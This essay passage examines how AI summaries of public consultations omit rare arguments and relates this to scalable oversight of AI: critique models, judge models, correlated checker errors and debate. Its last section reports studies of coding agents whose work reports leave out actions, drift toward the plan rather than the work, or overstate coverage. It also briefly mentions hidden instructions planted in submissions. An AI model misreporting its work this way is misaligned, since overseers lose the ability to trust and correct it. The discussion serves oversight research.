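Counting factions equally protects small factions, but it doesn't necessarily protect rare arguments. If the tester grouped the submissions in the pool by whether they supported the plan, the three people who mention the deed would join 4,497 other opponents, and their ratings would barely affect the average. If the tester gave those three their own faction, they would count as much as all the other opponents combined. The result depends on how finely the tester divides people, just as unweighted coverage depends on how finely the tester divides arguments.

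### How AI developers condense public views

AI developers face the same choices when they ask the public how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from public input. More recent projects have collected far more material, and models do much of the condensing.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI focused on preferences "shared across the crowd", so a rare view had little chance of leading to a change.

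OpenAI tried two ways of turning the answers into proposals. In one, a model looked for disagreements between participants and the Model Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

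That comparison is a small check for omissions, since it revealed something one method had left out. The other checks tested whether the proposals had support, which is closer to precision than recall. A change that mattered to three participants would hardly improve agreement with 1,000 people's rankings. OpenAI also acknowledges that it didn't take the final proposals back to participants, who might have noticed what was missing.

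*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria from this study in two versions. After cleaning, the full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, or about 15 per prompt. The short version usually keeps four per prompt. A model and human reviewers produced it by merging similar criteria and keeping the most highly rated ones that didn't conflict.

One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants wanted the model to warn about the legal risks and to state a clear moral objection. The short version keeps the warning and a challenge to sexist stereotypes but drops the explicit moral objection. On universal basic income, one participant suggested a payment that would prevent starvation but not cover all of a person's bills. The short version keeps that idea in a criterion about how such a payment could preserve the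 incentive to work.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views of their participants. They found that it matched people's overall rankings of new answers 76 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the full version. This shows that the four criteria are enough to predict what most people prefer. But a criterion that only one person cares about has little effect on an overall ranking, so the result doesn't show that the other 11 were unimportant.

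Publishing both versions is a good safeguard, since anyone can look up what the short one left out. The scoring of the full version is a compromise between counting people and counting ideas. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters has twice the weight of one with a single rater and the same average, instead of 16 times.

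Anthropic tested an AI interviewer in 1,250 interviews with professionals, then used it in December 2025 to ask Claude users what they wanted from AI. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic asked 81,000 people what they want from AI* gives the total as 80,508 people in 159 countries. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026), Claude also sorted the answers and picked out representative quotes. It assigned each person's hopes to one main category but could assign their concerns to several.

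Giving each person a single category makes the hopes easy to count, but the totals leave out one hope of anyone who had two. If the results were reduced to ten hopes, justified representation would guarantee a place only to a like-minded group of at least about 8,050 people. A hope that 800 people shared could be left out without breaking the rule. People could check for such losses by reading a random sample of the interviews without seeing the categories.

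In a separate survey, Anthropic gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms and asked which ones worried them. Job loss was the most common worry, at 64 per cent. A fixed list makes the percentages comparable, but that part of the survey can't reveal harms that aren't on the list.

### The case for leaving rare views out

Much of what only one person writes is noise. Hitzig and colleagues removed entries that don't belong in a summary, such as "+1", "I like this", and others that contradicted themselves or made no sense. But they also removed entries that seemed largely irrelevant to the prompt, and a model may label an unusual argument irrelevant if it fails to detect the connection. It might treat the deed as a digression in a consultation about leisure, for example. Staff can easily check for this by keeping what the model removes and reading a sample of it.

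Manipulation is a more serious worry. If a summary included every rare claim, one person could plant a false one and take up officials' time. People can also hide instructions to the model in their submissions. Gudiño-Rosero found that ordinary models were widely vulnerable to such instructions when writing consensus statements, especially when opinion was closely divided.

But leaving out rare views doesn't make a summary safe, because rules that count people can be exploited with duplicate submissions. If a bot operator added 556 identical opinions to 5,000 real ones, they would make up a tenth of the total and could claim one item in ten. Under a merit standard, sending the claim 556 times gains nothing, because the council checks the deed once. However, a council with few staff may not be able to investigate many invented deeds.

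Readability is the strongest reason to leave things out. Boehmer and colleagues limit the length of their slates because longer ones take more attention to read. Including an argument doesn't help the people who made it if nobody finishes the summary. The annex of omitted arguments suggested earlier partly addresses this concern.

Giving the three people who mention the deed more space than the 500 who want the flats doesn't give the three more power over the outcome. They are reporting a fact that affects everyone, including the 500. The objection of principle, that the extra space treats citizens unequally, is therefore weak here. It has more force when the rare view is only a preference, such as wanting the new building painted green.

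Whoever decides which rare views are arguments and which are preferences gains power, and officials might use it to favour points they already agree with. It therefore seems best to report preferences and arguments separately. One part of the summary can give the number and share of people who hold each view, and another can list the arguments that need an answer, whoever made them.

AI developers could divide their results in the same way. A developer mostly needs head counts to decide how formal a chatbot should sound. But a point from one crisis counsellor could be more useful than a thousand ratings when the developer is deciding how the chatbot should respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

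## What omissions do to human oversight of AI

A council that relies on an AI summary of 5,000 submissions is in much the same position as an engineer who relies on an AI system's report of its own work, because neither has time to go through the original material. AI safety researchers call the general problem of how people can supervise work too large or too hard to check directly, usually with help from AI, scalable oversight.

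Summaries are central to scalable oversight because the overseer reads them instead of the work. Someone responsible for dozens of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) will mostly use short reports to decide what to approve or investigate. As with a consultation summary, the overseer can fairly easily check a stated claim such as "all the tests passed", but to find an omission they have to do the reading that the report was meant to save them.

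*Judging Is Not Enumerating* gives a formal version of this problem. Suppose the overseer has a judge that is always right about whether an argument belongs in the summary but can assess only arguments that somebody names. Two consultations could differ only in one letter that the overseer hasn't read. The overseer couldn't tell them apart, and so can find particular omissions but can't certify that there are none.

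According to the paper, reviewers who mainly delete false entries make a text more accurate but not more complete. A report may therefore look more trustworthy after each round of review while omitting as much as it did at the start.

### Recursive book summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early large experiment in scalable oversight, which trained OpenAI models to summarise whole novels. Asking people to read each book before judging its summary would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Instead, a model summarised each book in parts and merged the summaries over several rounds, as some consultation tools do. The researchers trained the model on summaries written by people and on people's judgements of which of two model summaries was better.

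The reviewers compared each summary only with the text the model had just condensed. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries. If a passage summary left out a clue, the reviewer judging the summary one level up never saw the clue and so could not penalize the model for omitting it.

The finished book summaries "often leave out important details", and people rated them lower than the summaries from any single step. The researchers' main model's top-rated summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* starts with his election in 2008 and leaves out his upbringing, law school, marriage and time in the Senate, which the best human summary covers.

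Wu and colleagues were especially concerned about details that matter only in combination. A novel can show resentment building through small incidents, each too minor for a chapter summary. In a consultation, forty residents might each briefly mention a faint smell near the swimming pool. A model that summarises in batches could drop every mention, although together they suggest a gas leak.

These models could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so the quality of their summaries is little evidence of how well current models summarize. But any tool that works in stages has the same weakness if people check each stage only against the one before it.

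### Model-written critiques

A year later, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries. One summary said a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the useful critique was that it should have mentioned the setting was a video game.

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list the flaws in summaries of passages a few thousand tokens long, either unaided or with eight critiques from a model. People found about 50 per cent more flaws with the critiques. Most of the critiques were about missing content, and the number of flaws found also rose most in that category. Part of that increase may be trivial, because every summary leaves something out and a critic can always point to an omission. The researchers acknowledge that some of the critiques were nit-picky.

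In a stricter test, people deliberately wrote summaries with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The people who wrote the summaries judged about the same share of critiques valid in both cases (71 and 73 per cent), so the reviewers don't seem to have been accepting bad suggestions. Even with help, though, they missed more than half the intended flaws, in a task that took at most about ten minutes.

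The models could also sometimes detect that a summary was poor without producing a critique that explained why. So an overseer who receives no critique can't assume the model detected no problem.

### Whether judge models find omissions as well as errors

Recent studies mostly find that models are much worse at detecting missing content than false content. AbsenceBench showed this for deleted lines, and Fox and colleagues showed it for medical notes. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), judge models had to distinguish medical chatbot answers that clinicians considered complete from those they considered incomplete. The judge models' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across two datasets, where guessing gives 0.5.

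*C2-Faith* (2026) is closer to AI oversight because its judges reviewed the reasoning that models write before answering. Three judges detected altered reasoning 83 to 95 per cent of the time, but the one with the highest rate also flagged 30 per cent of the unaltered reasoning. Their coverage scores correlated only weakly with how much the researchers had deleted (0.33 at best).

False alarms can make a judge look better at finding omissions than it is. In one test from *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of words that were supposed to satisfy a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, and it could see every candidate word.

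| Change GPT-5.1 made | When the change was needed | When the list was already correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a wrong word | 94% | 64% | 30 points |
| Adding a missing word | 64% | 54% | 9 points |

The model restored 64 per cent of the missing words, but it also added words to more than half the lists that needed none. The 9-point difference between these rates could be due to chance.

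More time to reason might help. When GPT-5.1 had to write such lists itself, reasoning beforehand raised its F1 from 0.67 to 0.98. But a model can check each word against the double-letter rule, and no comparable rule determines which arguments a council needs to see.

The more general remedy is still to list the facts and check the summary for each one. Fox and colleagues had a doctor review ten notes on which their fact-by-fact check disagreed with their best judge that gave a single overall score. The doctor, a co-author who didn't know which verdict came from which method, sided with the fact-by-fact check every time. The check helps only if the list is complete, and a model usually has to write it.

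### Whether a second model catches what the first one drops

A second model could check for arguments the first left out. If each model misses 30 per cent of the important arguments, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9 per cent. If they miss exactly the same arguments, together they still miss 30 per cent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. If the two models' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses:

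share both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

When both rates are 30 per cent, this comes to 9 per cent plus 21 per cent times r.

| Correlation between misses | Share of arguments both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.26 | 14% |
| 0.36 | 17% |
| 0.77 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to infer, from each model's internal activity, whether the model classed a claim as true or false. The errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. For errors in the models' written answers, the average correlation was 0.25.

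Choosing a checker from another family made little difference. With one type of classifier, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another it rose from 8.4 to 8.9. Using a more accurate checker usually reduces shared misses more than using one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared misses from 17 to 14 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that misses 20 per cent instead of 30 reduces them to 13 per cent.

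*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 may overstate how similar the models' errors are when they write summaries, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

More capable models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as capability rose. Better models also make fewer errors, so two of them can still miss less together than two weaker models with independent errors. If two models each miss 10 per cent and the correlation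 is 0.77, both miss the same 8 per cent or so, compared with 9 per cent for two independent models that each miss 30 per cent. But 8 per cent is eight times what it would be if the better models' errors were independent.

All these correlations are for wrong answers, and omissions could behave differently. The most relevant evidence is on what models treat as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had models summarise texts at several lengths to see what they kept as the summaries got shorter. Their priorities were highly consistent, but asking the models directly what mattered did not reveal them.

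That may explain an apparently conflicting result. Fox and colleagues asked two successive models from one developer to grade how serious it would be to omit particular medical details, and the grades agreed little better than chance (kappa = 0.18). Two models can give different answers when asked what is important and still keep the same information when they summarise.

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and checked the answers against 243 arguments written by a professional debater. Across repeated runs with answers of 200 words or fewer, the share of arguments a model never asserted ranged from 25.5 to 34.6 per cent. All eight models prioritised socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments. This shared preference makes shared omissions likely,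 but the percentages don't show whether the models left out the same arguments. The models also answered from their own knowledge rather than summarising.

Two models can miss the same arguments even without a shared preference, because some arguments are harder to find. Suppose half the arguments are so common that neither model misses them, and each model misses 60 per cent of the rare half, or 30 per cent overall. Even if their misses among the rare arguments are independent, both models miss the same 36 per cent of those, or 18 per cent of the total. A decisive argument that only one person makes is likely to be in the rare half.

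A tester can plant arguments in the submissions to measure how much a particular pair of models overlap in what they miss. Suppose the summary leaves out 18 of 60 planted arguments, and the checker, working from the same submissions, also fails to list 18. If the misses were independent, about five arguments would be missing from both. If 15 are missing from both, the checker has recovered only three of the 18 that the summary left out.

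### Debate

Debate is meant to give the checker an incentive to search harder. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight.

For the pool consultation, one AI system could argue that the summary contains everything the council needs, and a second could argue that something is missing. The second system could win by quoting a letter about the deed. A councillor would then only have to check the quotation and decide whether it matters, which is far easier than searching 5,000 submissions without knowing what to look for.

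The evidence for debate is most encouraging when the judge can't see the source. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges answered questions about a passage they couldn't see but the debaters could quote. Debate could beat consultancy, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) defines as a single AI arguing for a randomly assigned answer. The gains were smaller in later experiments on mathematics, coding and logic. Consultancy can also be an artificially weak comparison, because the AI may have to defend an answer it would not otherwise give.

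The effect of debate also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments with 507 people on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. The title gives the main result, but individual AI judges varied. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, although the fall could be due to chance. If debate works best with human judges, it saves less labour than a fully automatic check.

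Debate has two further problems with omissions. The opponent can only raise an argument it has found, so if both systems overlook the deed, the debate will end without either mentioning it. A reward might make the opponent read more carefully, but won't necessarily help it recognise why the deed matters.

The opponent can also nearly always find something missing. If a summary covers 60 of 300 arguments, the opponent has 240 to choose from and an incentive to present the mural in the entrance hall as vital. The council could limit it to five objections, each with a quotation, and consider only those that could change the decision. Somebody would still have to judge which ones could, and a councillor without legal advice might dismiss the deed. Testers could plant decisive arguments in the consultation responses, delete them from the summaries, and count how often the opponent raises them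 and how often the judge agrees that they matter.

### Summaries of AI systems' own work

Coding agents already report on their own work to their users. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions in which agents took 355,942 actions, or about 61 per session. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log from the report alone.

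Most actions are routine, such as opening a file, and nobody wants to read about all of them, so those figures are less alarming than they sound. Low unweighted coverage can be acceptable in a consultation for the same reason. It matters more whether the report includes the few actions that would change the overseer's mind. Coverage was no lower in sessions that later needed human correction, so an overseer can't use a sparse report as a warning sign. More worryingly, the further an agent's work departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

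*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests whether omissions matter by comparing instructions based on an agent's report alone with those based on the report plus the missing facts. An omission matters if the instructions change. The same test would work for consultations. Officials could make a provisional decision from the summary, read the arguments it left out, and record whether they would change anything.

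Other findings from consultations should also carry over. For example, it should help to ask a judge model about specific facts, and a fact could be lost each time one agent summarises other agents' reports.

Some omissions should be easier to find in an agent's work than in a consultation, because software can log an agent's actions but no log can list the arguments in 5,000 letters. If the log is complete, an ordinary program can list every deleted file or failed test and check whether the report mentions it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers complained about reports that overstated how much an agent had covered. The program can check these claims too. If a report has to state how many files the agent reviewed, concealing skipped files would make that number false, and the program could detect this from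 the log.

However, coverage rates measured on consultations are a poor guide to coverage in agents' reports. A consultation summary may include an argument because 600 people made it, but an agent may take an important action only once. The agent is also describing its own performance. Saunders and colleagues warn that if evaluators don't check carefully, training can teach a model to produce work that looks good to them but has systematic flaws. A model summarising letters about a swimming pool has no comparable incentive to omit some points rather than others. The list of what an agent's report should contain should therefore come from the log, not from the agent.

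Consultations also have a safeguard that agents' reports lack, because the people who wrote in can complain if the published summary leaves out their point.
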